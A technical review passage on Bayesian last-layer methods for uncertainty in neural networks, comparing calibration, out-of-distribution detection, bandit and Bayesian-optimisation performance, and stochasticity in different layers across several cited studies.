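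The temperature fitted on another dataset made calibration worse than plain CLIP on Food-101 and CIFAR-10, so a fitted temperature does not always transfer. An adjustment that depends on the input has the best chance of helping when the target task has no labels, because the temperature cannot be refitted without them. With labels from each target task, a refitted temperature would be the stronger baseline, but this comparison does not include it.

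The method adds less than 5% to the running time of the smaller CLIP model. It needs image-caption pairs like those in the original training data, which companies often keep private, so Baumann and colleagues repeated the estimate with a different public collection of captioned images. The ECE stayed the same or fell on five datasets, but on SUN397 it rose from 2.06% to 3.89%, which is worse than temperature scaling.

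## Unfamiliar inputs and decisions that depend on uncertainty

On a standard test set, a Bayesian last layer improves calibration little once the temperature is well chosen. It should help more on unfamiliar inputs, because weight uncertainty affects predictions more there. Far from the training data, this uncertainty provably limits the confidence of two-class ReLU networks.

Researchers test uncertainty estimates in three ways. Tests on shifted data keep the classes the network learned but use inputs that look different, such as blurred photographs, and measure whether the predicted probabilities still match the accuracy. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses inputs that belong to none of those classes, so the model should be less confident than it is on ordinary inputs. In decision tasks, a system uses its uncertainty to choose what to try next and is scored by the reward it collects.

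### Calibration on shifted data

Suppose a two-class network is 90% confident on both sharp and blurred images, but is right 90% of the time on the sharp ones and only 70% on the blurred ones. To lower its confidence on the blurred images to 70%, averaging over the last layer's weights would have to divide the class score by 2.6. By the usual formula, this requires a score variance of about 15 on the blurred images and almost zero on the sharp ones. A Bayesian last layer can produce this difference only if blurring moves the features in directions that are rare in the training images.

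Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, included last-layer methods in a large early test of this kind. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then corrupted the test images in 16 ways at five strengths each. One last-layer method applied variational inference to the last layer's weights, with a separate variance for each weight, and was trained by sampling. Another applied dropout only to the features entering the last layer. The comparison also included temperature scaling, dropout throughout the network and ensembles of ten networks.

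Under mild corruption, all the methods had similarly low ECE. Under strong corruption, the temperature-scaled network's ECE rose steeply, although it stayed well below the unscaled network's. Ensembles did best there, ahead of both last-layer methods. Doubling the number of filters in an ordinary network improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or strong corruption, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone. These results confirm that a temperature fitted on familiar images does not keep a network well calibrated under strong corruption, but they provide no evidence that randomness in the last layer is enough to fix this.

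The last-layer methods of 2019 were cruder than current ones. Marković and colleagues ran a newer test with the DINOv3-Huge models they had fine-tuned on ImageNet. They used four other image sets with ImageNet classes: ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions), ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled earlier classifiers), ImageNet-V2 (a fresh collection of similar photographs) and ImageNet-Sketch. They fitted the baseline's temperature on ordinary ImageNet images and kept it fixed for these four sets. The table shows the final scores averaged over the four sets.

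| | Ordinary layer, temperature-scaled | VBLL | Probit filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.2% | 83.7% | 84.0% |
| NLL | 0.719 | 0.704 | 0.696 |
| Brier score | 0.248 | 0.242 | 0.235 |

The filter leads on every score, but its lead over VBLL in accuracy and NLL is only about one standard deviation across runs. VBLL beats the temperature-scaled layer on all three scores, although it trailed on all three on ordinary ImageNet images. A temperature that no longer fits could partly explain this reversal, but better calibration cannot be the whole reason, because VBLL also classified more images correctly. The hyperparameter search may also have contributed, since it selected a KL weight at least 30 times larger than on any of the five linear-probing tasks, which probably left VBLL with more uncertainty about its weights.

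The averages hide differences between the sets. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the filter had the best accuracy, NLL and Brier score for almost the whole run. On ImageNet-V2 it was the most accurate, but by the end the three methods had similar NLLs. On ImageNet-Sketch it finished with the worst NLL, 1.33 against 1.29 for the ordinary layer and 1.25 for VBLL. The three methods had similar accuracy and Brier scores there, so the filter probably gave some wrong answers with extreme confidence, which the NLL penalizes much more than the Brier score does.

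### Detecting inputs from another source

The simplest detector flags an input when the model's confidence, its highest class probability, is low. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a badly calibrated model can still be a good detector.

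Harrison and colleagues measured the AUC for their Wide ResNets, using SVHN's house numbers as an easy case and the other CIFAR dataset as a hard one. Each column heading lists the network's training dataset first.

| Method | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.799 | 0.795 |
| VBLL, joint training | 0.969 | 0.900 | 0.849 | 0.791 |
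| VBLL, after training | 0.943 | 0.895 | 0.843 | 0.804 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.965 | 0.898 | 0.834 | 0.811 |
| SNGP | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| Generative VBLL, joint training | 0.925 | 0.804 | 0.767 | 0.752 |
| Generative VBLL, after training | 0.729 | 0.661 | 0.638 | 0.652 |

Jointly trained VBLL has the highest AUC in both SVHN columns. With CIFAR-10, it reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 5.4% to 3.1%. When the unfamiliar images come from the other CIFAR dataset, its AUC is within 0.01 of the plain network's, and the ensemble does best. VBLL fitted after training does no better than the plain network on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so the gain there must come from joint training changing the features.

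Last-layer Laplace was so underconfident on CIFAR-100 that its ECE was twice the plain network's, but it detected unfamiliar images better than the plain network in both CIFAR-100 columns. A posterior that is too wide can lower confidence on all images but lower it most on unfamiliar ones.

The generative version did worse than the plain network in every column, even though it models where the features of each class lie and can flag an input whose features are improbable under every class. Harrison and colleagues explain that it is trained to predict the right label, which does little to make its model of the features accurate. When they re-estimated the spread of each class from the trained features, the AUC on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.950 and 0.893, about the level of the plain network. They advise against using the re-estimated spreads for class predictions, which become far too confident.

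Marković and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on frozen DINOv3-Huge features, with a tuned and temperature-scaled baseline. They set the confidence threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then report the false-positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images that also pass.

| Familiar, unfamiliar | Ordinary layer, temperature-scaled | VBLL | Probit filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
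| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.037 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.276 | 0.256 | 0.179 |

Of 10,000 house-number images, the CIFAR-10 filter would let through 81, VBLL 258, and the ordinary layer 318. These differences are large relative to the variation across ten seeds.

Weight uncertainty may explain part of this advantage. The process noise found by the search was about 3,000 times larger for CIFAR-10 than for Food-101. If CIFAR features have about the same scale as those of the probing tasks, the filter's input-dependent temperature s(x) could be as high as 1.5 to 2.1 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 image, whereas on Food-101 it was almost exactly 1. Marković and colleagues also repeated the search with a different rule for scoring trials, which led to the smallest process noise allowed. The false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 against SVHN then tripled, to about VBLL's level. The process noise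 also affects the mean weights, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight uncertainty.

Detection was much harder for the models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Averaged over the four shifted sets, the final AUC was 0.677 for the filter, 0.662 for the ordinary layer and 0.656 for VBLL. As expected, no method did much better than chance on ImageNet-V2, since it contains new photographs of the same kind. The filter had the highest AUC on three of the sets, but the ordinary layer did better on ImageNet-R (0.673 against 0.663).

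Detection on ImageNet-R also got worse as fine-tuning continued. From its peak partway through training, the AUC fell by 0.059 for the ordinary layer, 0.073 for the filter and 0.028 for VBLL, while accuracy and NLL held steady or improved. The declines on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch were smaller. Because the ordinary layer also declined and has no weight uncertainty, Marković and colleagues attribute the decline to the closer fit to ImageNet, which also raises confidence on unfamiliar images. Stopping earlier would improve detection, but in-distribution validation scores could not be used to decide when to stop.

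### Feature collapse

A last layer can distinguish inputs only if the backbone gives them different features. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term feature collapse for when the backbone maps distinct inputs to identical features. In their example, a network trained on cats and dogs receives a picture of a mouse. The mouse's features differ clearly from a cat's in the earlier layers, but this difference is gone by the last layer, and the network confidently labels the mouse a cat.

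Suppose cats have the features (1, 0), and the posterior variance is 0.001 for the first weight and 1 for the second, which no training image uses. If the backbone gives the mouse the features (0.6, 0.8), its score has a variance of 0.64, and averaging over the posterior lowers the confidence. If the backbone gives the mouse the features (1, 0), its score has a variance of 0.001, the same as for a cat. Watson and colleagues described a similar collapse in regression networks.

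Training a classifier encourages this, because keeping information that does not separate the training classes does not lower the loss. If training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly, the features of each class contract towards their average, an effect known as neural collapse. This may contribute to the decline in detection during fine-tuning. DINOv3 learned its features without class labels, so a frozen DINOv3 backbone should be less likely to discard what distinguishes a house number from a photograph of an animal.

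One remedy constrains the backbone during training. For any two inputs, the distance between their features must be at least L₁ and at most L₂ times a meaningful distance between the inputs. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit keeps similar inputs close together so that the network can generalise. Spectral normalisation, the usual approximation, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. It relies on residual layers, which add their input to their output. SNGP uses spectral normalisation, but its AUCs were within 0.01 of jointly trained VBLL's in all four columns of the table, so the constraint brought no clear advantage there.

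Jimenez and Katzfuss instead leave the trained network unchanged and attach a probabilistic output layer to an earlier layer. For each layer, they divide the variance of the features within classes by their total variance, and treat a ratio below 0.2 as a sign of collapse. Among the layers above that cutoff, they choose the one where assigning each image to the nearest class average gives the highest accuracy. They report that this matches or exceeds methods that require retraining, both in detecting unfamiliar inputs and in estimating uncertainty on familiar data. It also works for networks without residual layers.

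### The wheel bandit

In a decision task, uncertainty can be useful even when it is poorly calibrated, because it makes a system try options it knows little about. A common way to do this is Thompson sampling, which draws one set of weights from the posterior, takes the action with the highest predicted reward under those weights, and updates the posterior with the result. Suppose action A has an estimated reward of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and action B has an estimated reward of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A system that always follows the higher estimate would never try B, but Thompson sampling picks it about 35% of the time.

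Harrison and colleagues tested VBLL with Thompson sampling on the wheel bandit, which Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek introduced in 2018. At each step, the system receives a random point in a disc and picks one of five actions. The first action always gives a moderate reward. In the outer ring, beyond radius δ, one of the other four gives a much larger reward, and which one depends on the quadrant. As δ approaches 1, the ring becomes thin, and a system that explores too little may never learn that it offers larger rewards.

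The score is regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best action, expressed as a percentage of what a random player loses. Cumulative regret covers the whole run, while simple regret covers only the last 500 steps and so measures how good the final model is. For each δ, the table compares VBLL with the best of the earlier methods, which include Bayesian linear regression on the features of a trained network.

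| δ | Points in the ring | Cumulative regret: VBLL | Best earlier method | Simple regret: VBLL | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 0.89 | 1.60 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.54 | 4.32 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 4.82 | 8.99 | 4.16 | 4.08 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 24.44 | 37.77 | 21.05 | 25.42 |

With default priors, VBLL cut cumulative regret by 35% to 52%. Its simple regret was about the same as the best earlier method's, except at δ = 0.99. VBLL therefore learned faster but usually ended up with a model of similar quality, which is consistent with more efficient exploration. At δ = 0.99, the ordinary neural linear method had a cumulative regret of 52.64, so how the last layer is fitted matters a great deal here. The experiment did not test the same VBLL network choosing actions from its mean weights alone, a comparison that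 would have shown how much the posterior contributed.

### Bayesian optimisation

*Bayesian Optimization via Continual Variational Last Layer Training* (Brunzema, Jordahn and colleagues, 2024) applied VBLL to Bayesian optimization, for which Snoek and colleagues had used a Bayesian last layer in 2015. The model predicts the outcomes of untried settings and must be updated with one new result after each experiment. Retraining the network every time is slow, but if the features are fixed, the last layer can be updated exactly in a number of operations proportional to the square of the feature width.

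Since this update and VBLL training optimise the same objective, quick updates can be alternated with full retraining. Their rule rescales outcomes to a variance of 1 and retrains from a new random start when the model assigns the new result a log probability density below zero. If the model predicts with a standard deviation of 0.1, a result within 0.17 of the prediction triggers only the quick update. If the standard deviation is above 0.4, the rule always retrains, however accurate the prediction was.

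Their comparison included Gaussian processes, last-layer Laplace, ensembles of five networks and deep kernel learning, which trains a Gaussian process on top of a network. On classic low-dimensional test functions, Gaussian processes did well and VBLL was generally level with or better than the other neural methods. With Thompson sampling, VBLL beat every other method on the Ackley function, which has many local optima, in two and five dimensions. On problems with 12, 25 and 200 dimensions, VBLL and last-layer Laplace were consistently the best with Thompson sampling. The two were close on these problems, although Brunzema and colleagues conclude that VBLL outperforms Laplace methods. Their clearer argument for VBLL is that Laplace seemed more sensitive to noisy measurements.

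A Bayesian last layer also makes Thompson sampling easier. One draw of the weights gives an ordinary function, which a standard optimiser can maximise by following the gradient. With a Gaussian process, Brunzema and colleagues had to draw values at up to 5,000 candidate points and take the best. When the task was to design an oil-absorbing material with three competing goals, every method that used the standard criterion, expected improvement, crashed because of numerical errors. VBLL with Thompson sampling kept running and found better trade-offs.

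VBLL was the slowest method to train on the smaller problems because its standard version fits a new network after every experiment. The quick updates cut this time substantially, with only slightly worse results on most problems. But on the 200-dimensional problem, the version with the retraining rule stalled when it used expected improvement instead of Thompson sampling. The computing time hardly matters when each experiment is itself slow or expensive, as in drug discovery.

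Brunzema and colleagues also tried a deterministic baseline, with no distribution over the weights. After each experiment, they trained the network from a new random start and tested the setting with the best predicted result. This did surprisingly well on the synthetic functions, though it did not match the other methods, and its results on the simpler functions varied much more between runs. The random starts gave it some exploration, because each new network fits the same data differently. The standard VBLL version also restarts its backbone each time, so some of its exploration comes from the backbone rather than the last-layer posterior.

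## Comparing a random last layer with randomness in other layers

A Bayesian last layer ignores uncertainty about the features, so researchers have usually treated it as an approximation that needs less computation than a network in which every weight is random. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) questioned that view. They found no consistent benefit from making every weight random, but their results don't show that the last layer is the best one to make random.

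### What a random last layer cannot represent

Sharma and colleagues first asked what a network can predict when only a few of its parts are random. One can write any random outcome y that depends on an input x as a fixed function of x and independent Gaussian noise η. For example, if y is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and x, then y = x·Φ(η), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A network that receives both x and η only has to learn a fixed function, and a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function.

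Their theorem follows from this. If the outcome has n dimensions and the function that turns noise into outcomes is continuous, a network with fixed weights can approximate the distribution of outcomes as closely as one likes using only n random numbers. These can be extra inputs or random biases in a hidden layer. The network also needs enough ordinary units to carry x forward intact, and a wide layer after the noise.

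A random last layer does not meet these conditions in regression, because the output wᵀφ(x) is linear in w and is therefore Gaussian if w is. Suppose the outcome is near +1 or near −1 with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value. The best Gaussian prediction has mean 0 and variance 1.01, and its NLL is 1.42, compared with −0.19 for the true distribution. A network with one random bias in its first layer could come close to the true distribution by passing the noise through a steep S-shaped function before the output.

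This is not an obstacle in classification, because a deterministic network can output the probabilities of all K classes directly, and a single random draw then picks the class.

The theorem concerns noise in the data, not uncertainty from having too little data. A deterministic network that outputs the positions and widths of several peaks would also represent the two-valued outcome. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. It is therefore a reason to choose the output distribution carefully in regression, but only a weak reason to make earlier weights Bayesian.

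The theorem also doesn't support making every weight random. If every unit in a layer is noisy, the layer can lose information about x. Sharma and colleagues trained a small network in which every weight had a standard deviation of at least 0.25, and it could not match the mean of a simple one-dimensional function, although the same network with one random bias could. *Partially Stochastic Infinitely Deep Bayesian Neural Networks* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Meunier and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to networks whose weights change continuously with depth.

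### Random weights in different layers

Sharma and colleagues argued that nobody can accurately compute a posterior over all the weights of a large network, though a stricter Bayesian would want one because all the weights are unknown. They examined three long HMC runs that another group had made on CIFAR-10 with 512 specialised processors. If each run had explored the whole posterior, the three would have given nearly the same predictions. All three agreed on 90% of the ordinary test images, but on fewer than 60% for some kinds of corrupted image. Resampling a single run gave agreement above 94%, so too few samples did not cause the disagreement.

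They then compared different choices of which weights to make random. In the largest test, they trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 by variational inference, with a separate variance for each random weight and five draws per prediction. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Random weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy | NLL | CIFAR-100 accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.61% | 0.187 | 79.33% | 0.862 |
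| Input layer | 95.70% | 0.187 | 79.49% | 0.861 |
| Output layer | 95.60% | 0.189 | 78.92% | 0.933 |
| Last block and output layer | 95.59% | 0.168 | 79.00% | 0.834 |
| All layers | 94.69% | 0.214 | 77.68% | 0.944 |

On CIFAR-100, the network with only a random output layer did worse than the deterministic network, by about four times the combined standard error. With the last block of layers random as well, it did better than the deterministic network. The fully random network was the worst on every score, even though Sharma and colleagues used settings tuned for it and for the deterministic network, and did no tuning for the others.

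The random last block lowers the NLL modestly, by 3% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on CIFAR-10, and the comparison has no temperature-scaled baseline. In David's experiment, fitting a temperature lowered a CIFAR-100 network's NLL by 8%. Random weights during training also act as a regulariser and change the features, so part of the gain may not come from averaging at test time.

The result for the output layer may reflect this training method more than Bayesian last layers in general. VBLL, which avoids sampling during training, improved on its plain network with the same architecture. But that plain network had an NLL of 0.941, worse than every row in this table except the fully random network, so the baselines differ by more than most of the methods do.

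A network with only a random output layer did better than a fully random one in a small regression test. Sharma and colleagues used the same kind of variational inference to fit both networks to about 1,000 points, in two groups with a gap between them. The fully random network was overconfident in the gap, while the other was much less certain there and had 1/200 as many random weights. Giving each weight a separate variance is a crude approximation, and it does less harm in one linear layer than in several layers, where its errors pass from one to the next.

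They varied the number of random weights on several UCI datasets using HMC, which is far more accurate. They trained a small network normally, then sampled only the weights with the largest absolute values and kept the rest fixed. On ordinary splits, the test likelihood improved with the first random weights and then levelled off. On splits that held out the middle 10% of one column, it improved and then got worse as more weights became random, despite the more accurate inference.

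Two further image tests on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version used a smaller Wide ResNet. A Laplace approximation over the input and output layers had a slightly better NLL than one over the whole network, with 900 times fewer random weights. With SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights an optimiser passes through during training, making the whole network random gave better results than a deterministic network, most clearly on heavily corrupted images. Applying SWAG to only the input layer and first block gave better results than either.

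The best place for the randomness thus depended on the inference method. A random output layer needs only one pass through the backbone for any number of samples, while a random input layer normally needs a full pass for each sample.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues found a similar lack of pattern. They made different parts of an infinitely deep network random and tested it on CIFAR-10.

| Random part | Accuracy | ECE |
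|---|---|---|
| Early depths | 85.3% | 3.6% |
| Late depths | 87.8% | 4.7% |
| Some weights at every depth | 87.8% | 4.3% |
| All weights | 86.0% | 9.1% |

Making the early layers random gave the lowest ECE but also the lowest accuracy. This setup doesn't isolate the effect of the early layers, because the later weights start from the random early ones and so are random too. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues varied the fraction of the depth that was random, found no correlation between it and accuracy or the uncertainty scores, and settled on 10%.

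They also list an ordinary 32-layer network at 87.4% accuracy and 8.5% ECE, and one with last-layer Laplace at 92.1% and 3.0%. Last-layer Laplace cannot plausibly have added almost five points of accuracy, so it must have been applied to a better network. The difference in ECE therefore does not isolate its effect on calibration.

### Two kernels

*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, which Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, makes a more direct comparison. It replaces a trained network by its linear approximation around the trained weights:

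f(x) + J(x)(θ − θ̂)

Here f(x) is the trained network's output, θ̂ holds the trained values of the weights treated as uncertain, θ holds their other possible values, and J(x) contains the derivatives of the output with respect to those weights. With independent Gaussian priors of equal variance, the prior covariance between the outputs at two inputs is proportional to

J(x)J(x′)ᵀ

This function gives the covariance between predictions at any two inputs, so it is a kernel. If only the last layer is uncertain, J(x) is the feature vector φ(x), and the kernel is φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), known as the conjugate kernel. If all the weights are uncertain, the kernel is the neural tangent kernel, which equals the conjugate kernel plus a contribution from the earlier layers.

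Randomness in the earlier layers can add to the output variance. For example, let a network with one ReLU unit have the output w·ReLU(vx + b), with trained values w = 1, v = 1 and b = 0, and a prior variance of 1 for every weight. For positive x, the derivatives with respect to w, v and b are x, x and 1. To first order, the output variance is therefore x² if only w, the last-layer weight, is random, and 2x² + 1 if all three weights are.

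| Input | Variance from the last layer | Variance from all weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 |

A wider prior on the last layer cannot make up this difference, because it would multiply 0.01 and 4 by the same number. When the feature is close to zero, its weight hardly affects the output, but a change in the bias still shifts the output. The question is whether such differences matter in large networks.

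### The free-energy comparison

Wilson and colleagues judged the kernels by their Bayes free energy, the negative log marginal likelihood, so lower is better. They considered networks with random, untrained weights and let the number of training examples and the layer widths grow in fixed proportion. The targets were independent draws from a standard Gaussian, unrelated to the inputs. For such targets, no model can have an average free energy per example below 1.419.

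Both kernels approach this limit, given the right prior variance, when the layers are much wider than the number of examples. When the examples far outnumber the units in each layer, only the neural tangent kernel reaches it. The paper's main theorem therefore includes a regime that favours the full network, although its conclusion states that there is none. This regime is common. For example, a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, or about 625 per feature.

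The reason for the gap is simple. The conjugate kernel has at most as many independent directions as there are features, so it can explain almost none of the variation in a much larger set of random targets. The model must treat the rest as noise. If its assumed noise variance is τ, the free energy per example tends to

½(1/τ + ln 2πτ)

This is 48.6 for τ = 0.01 but 1.422 for τ = 0.9, close to the limit. In the full network, the earlier layers add something close to an independent variance for each training example, which makes up for a noise variance that is too small. So for random targets, the full network's advantage in this regime largely disappears once the noise variance is about right.

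Wilson and colleagues trained small networks on simulated data, images and UCI datasets, then recomputed the free energy using each trained network's output as the mean prediction. The last-layer kernel was worse than the full network's before training but better afterwards. They take this as a sign that the full network's advantage was an artefact of random weights.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. The free energy consists of a misfit term and a determinant term. When the network fits its training data almost perfectly, the misfit term is close to zero and only the determinant term matters. A smaller kernel makes that term smaller, and the conjugate kernel is never larger than the neural tangent kernel, which contains it. With the same noise and prior settings, the last layer must therefore have the lower free energy after a perfect fit. By the same argument, a kernel of zero,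 which is the deterministic network, would have a lower free energy than either. The calculation also uses the training data twice, first to fit the mean and then to score it, so it cannot show which kernel gives better uncertainty estimates on new data.

### Trained networks compared

The experiments on test data are more informative. Wilson and colleagues drew samples from both linearised models by perturbing the trained weights at random and then running gradient descent on the training data again. For the last-layer model, they perturbed only that layer's weights.

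On nine UCI datasets, the last-layer version had a lower NLL on seven and the full version on two, but most of the gaps were smaller than the spread between runs. The largest reliable gap was on a dataset of songs, where the last-layer version had an NLL of 0.40 and the full version 0.65. Both versions had a regression ECE of at most 0.012, which is expected because Wilson and colleagues chose the width of each posterior to minimise regression ECE on validation data.

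The image experiments used ResNets and several measures of uncertainty. Differences in log density reflect only the variances, because every method uses the trained network's class scores as the mean. On CIFAR-100 the log density was −1.046 for the last layer and −1.052 for the full network, and on ImageNet it was −0.963 and −0.961 (higher is better). Averaged over eight combinations of network and dataset, the two differed by less than 1%. Sampling on CIFAR-10 took 34 seconds for the last layer and about seven and a half minutes for the full network. On ImageNet, the last layer took 10.7 hours and 15 gigabytes of memory, while the full network took 22.0 hours and 66 gigabytes.

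The two versions performed slightly differently on unfamiliar images. The next table gives the AUC for separating correctly classified familiar images from unfamiliar ones by mutual information, which measures how much the sampled predictions disagree.

| Network and training data | Last layer | All weights | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, MNIST | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.994 |
| ResNet-9, Fashion-MNIST | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
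| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.919 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| ResNet-50, SVHN | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.957 |

In all five rows, letting more of the network vary helped a little, and an ensemble, whose members learn different features, helped more. On ImageNet, however, the last layer scored 0.918 and the full network 0.895, and an ensemble took too much compute to run. When Wilson and colleagues used the variance of the top class probability as the score, the last layer also did better on CIFAR-100, at 0.838 to 0.792. The scores have no error bars, so the small gaps could be due to chance.

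Wilson and colleagues suggest that uncertainty in a network comes from how it uses its features rather than from the features themselves. The agreement in the table between the two linearised versions is not enough to support this claim, because both start from the same trained network and describe only small changes to it.

They fine-tuned GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, to classify IMDB film reviews, and tested how well the variance of its predictions separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.842 for the full network and 0.823 for the last layer, with standard deviations over five runs of 0.015 and 0.025. The gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so it is unclear whether the two really differ. The last-layer version took 0.26 hours and 21 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.55 hours and 71 gigabytes for the full network.

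All these tests compare Bayesian methods only with one another. None includes a temperature-scaled deterministic network, or uses the network's plain confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The last-layer and whole-network versions would still score equally even if neither improved on those baselines. The results are a good reason to choose the last layer over the whole network for someone who has already decided on a linearised Bayesian method, but they are not evidence that a Bayesian last layer beats an ordinary one.

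### Early and late layers in language models

Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Dialameh and colleagues fine-tuned two such models and then applied a Laplace approximation to the second weight matrix of every expert. To find out which depths mattered, they divided the layers into quarters and left out one quarter at a time. The table gives ECE and NLL on OpenBookQA.

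| Expert layers with random weights | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1%, 0.99 | 16.4%, 1.1 |
| All but the first quarter | 13.5%, 0.89 | 15.2%, 1.10 |
| All but the second quarter | 9.6%, 0.75 | 10.1%, 0.83 |
| All but the third quarter | 7.9%, 0.70 | 8.7%, 0.75 |
| All but the last quarter | 6.6%, 0.65 | 7.1%, 0.69 |
| All | 5.8%, 0.60 | 5.9%, 0.6 |

Leaving out the first quarter removed most of the improvement in ECE, while leaving out the last quarter removed about a point. But the random weights were all inside experts, so the test does not include the model's final linear layer. It also has no version with random weights in the last quarter alone. Dialameh and colleagues list temperature scaling as a baseline, but their results tables have no row for it.

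Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, train a distribution over LoRA adapter weights. Their comparisons include temperature scaling, a Laplace approximation on the last layer alone, and one on all the adapter weights. The table gives the ECE and NLL of Llama-2-7B on six tasks.

| Task | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
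| WinoGrande, small | 30.8%, 2.75 | 12.8%, 0.68 | 11.6%, 0.68 | 7.8%, 0.66 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 24.9%, 2.43 | 6.3%, 0.58 | 3.8%, 0.56 | 4.8%, 0.55 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1%, 1.64 | 4.6%, 0.90 | 5.6%, 0.94 | 7.5%, 0.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9%, 0.54 | 4.7%, 0.43 | 4.2%, 0.44 | 3.4%, 0.41 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8%, 0.71 | 7.2%, 0.67 | 5.4%, 0.66 | 3.5%, 0.62 |
| BoolQ | 7.4%, 0.43 | 2.5%, 0.35 | 1.7%, 0.35 | 1.9%, 0.34 |

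The last-layer and all-adapter versions of Laplace each have the lower ECE on three of the six tasks. The all-adapter version has the lower NLL on all six, by 0.01 to 0.08. Temperature scaling alone achieves nearly all of the improvement in NLL, matching last-layer Laplace on that measure. At prediction time, the last-layer version took 1.9 times as long as ordinary LoRA, and the all-adapter version took 4.4 times as long.

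Lin and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA on other question sets. Last-layer Laplace had an average NLL of 1.15 over six such sets, against 1.17 for Laplace on all the adapters and 1.20 for temperature scaling. However, its ECE was much worse, at 21.3% on ARC-Challenge against 5.5% for Laplace on all the adapters.

The ECE and NLL of last-layer Laplace on the engineering questions are hard to reconcile. Its accuracy was 38.9%, its ECE 39.7% and its NLL 1.27. Confidence cannot be 40 points below an accuracy of 39%, so the model must have been overconfident, with an average confidence of about 79%. If the remaining probability were spread evenly over the other three answers, the NLL would be about 1.7. Ordinary LoRA, with almost the same ECE, had an NLL of 2.19. At least one of the columns of last-layer results is probably wrong, and the apparent calibration failure of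 last-layer Laplace under shift needs a second test before anyone relies on it.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Much of the disagreement may come from how each study set the amount of randomness. In an invented example, four quarters of a network contribute 1.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to the variance of a class score. The total is 2.3, and by the usual formula the score is divided by 1.38. Removing the randomness in the first quarter lowers the variance to 0.8 and the divisor to 1.15, while removing it in the last quarter lowers the divisor only to 1.37. Randomness in the early layers would then seem necessary to correct overconfidence. But multiplying the remaining variance of 0.8 by 2.9 would restore the divisor to 1.38 on average.

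Wilson and colleagues rescaled each method's variance using validation data, which removes the effect of how much variance each method adds, and found little difference between the last layer and the whole network. Dialameh and colleagues do not describe any such rescaling for their reduced versions. Their experiment may therefore have measured which layers add the most variance, since a change in an early layer can affect the output through more later layers. Fine-tuned models are often so overconfident that any extra variance helps.

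Rescaling cannot fix feature collapse, in which a familiar and an unfamiliar input have the same features at the last layer. Derivatives with respect to earlier weights can still differ, because the two inputs produce different values in the earlier layers. This would explain why the full network did slightly better on unfamiliar images in most of Wilson and colleagues' tests but no better on familiar ones.

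*Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) approximates what the earlier layers add to the neural tangent kernel by a correction in the space of last-layer features. It then runs ordinary Bayesian linear regression on the transformed features, so prediction takes no more computation than with a standard Bayesian last layer. Computing the correction on a random subset of the training data also saves computation. The paper proves that, without this subsampling, the variance is never smaller than with a standard Bayesian last layer.

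A larger variance is an improvement only where the model should be less certain. The method can correct the size of the uncertainty in different directions, but it cannot separate inputs that the backbone maps to the same last-layer features. Such inputs still get identical variances because the transformed features are a function of the original ones.

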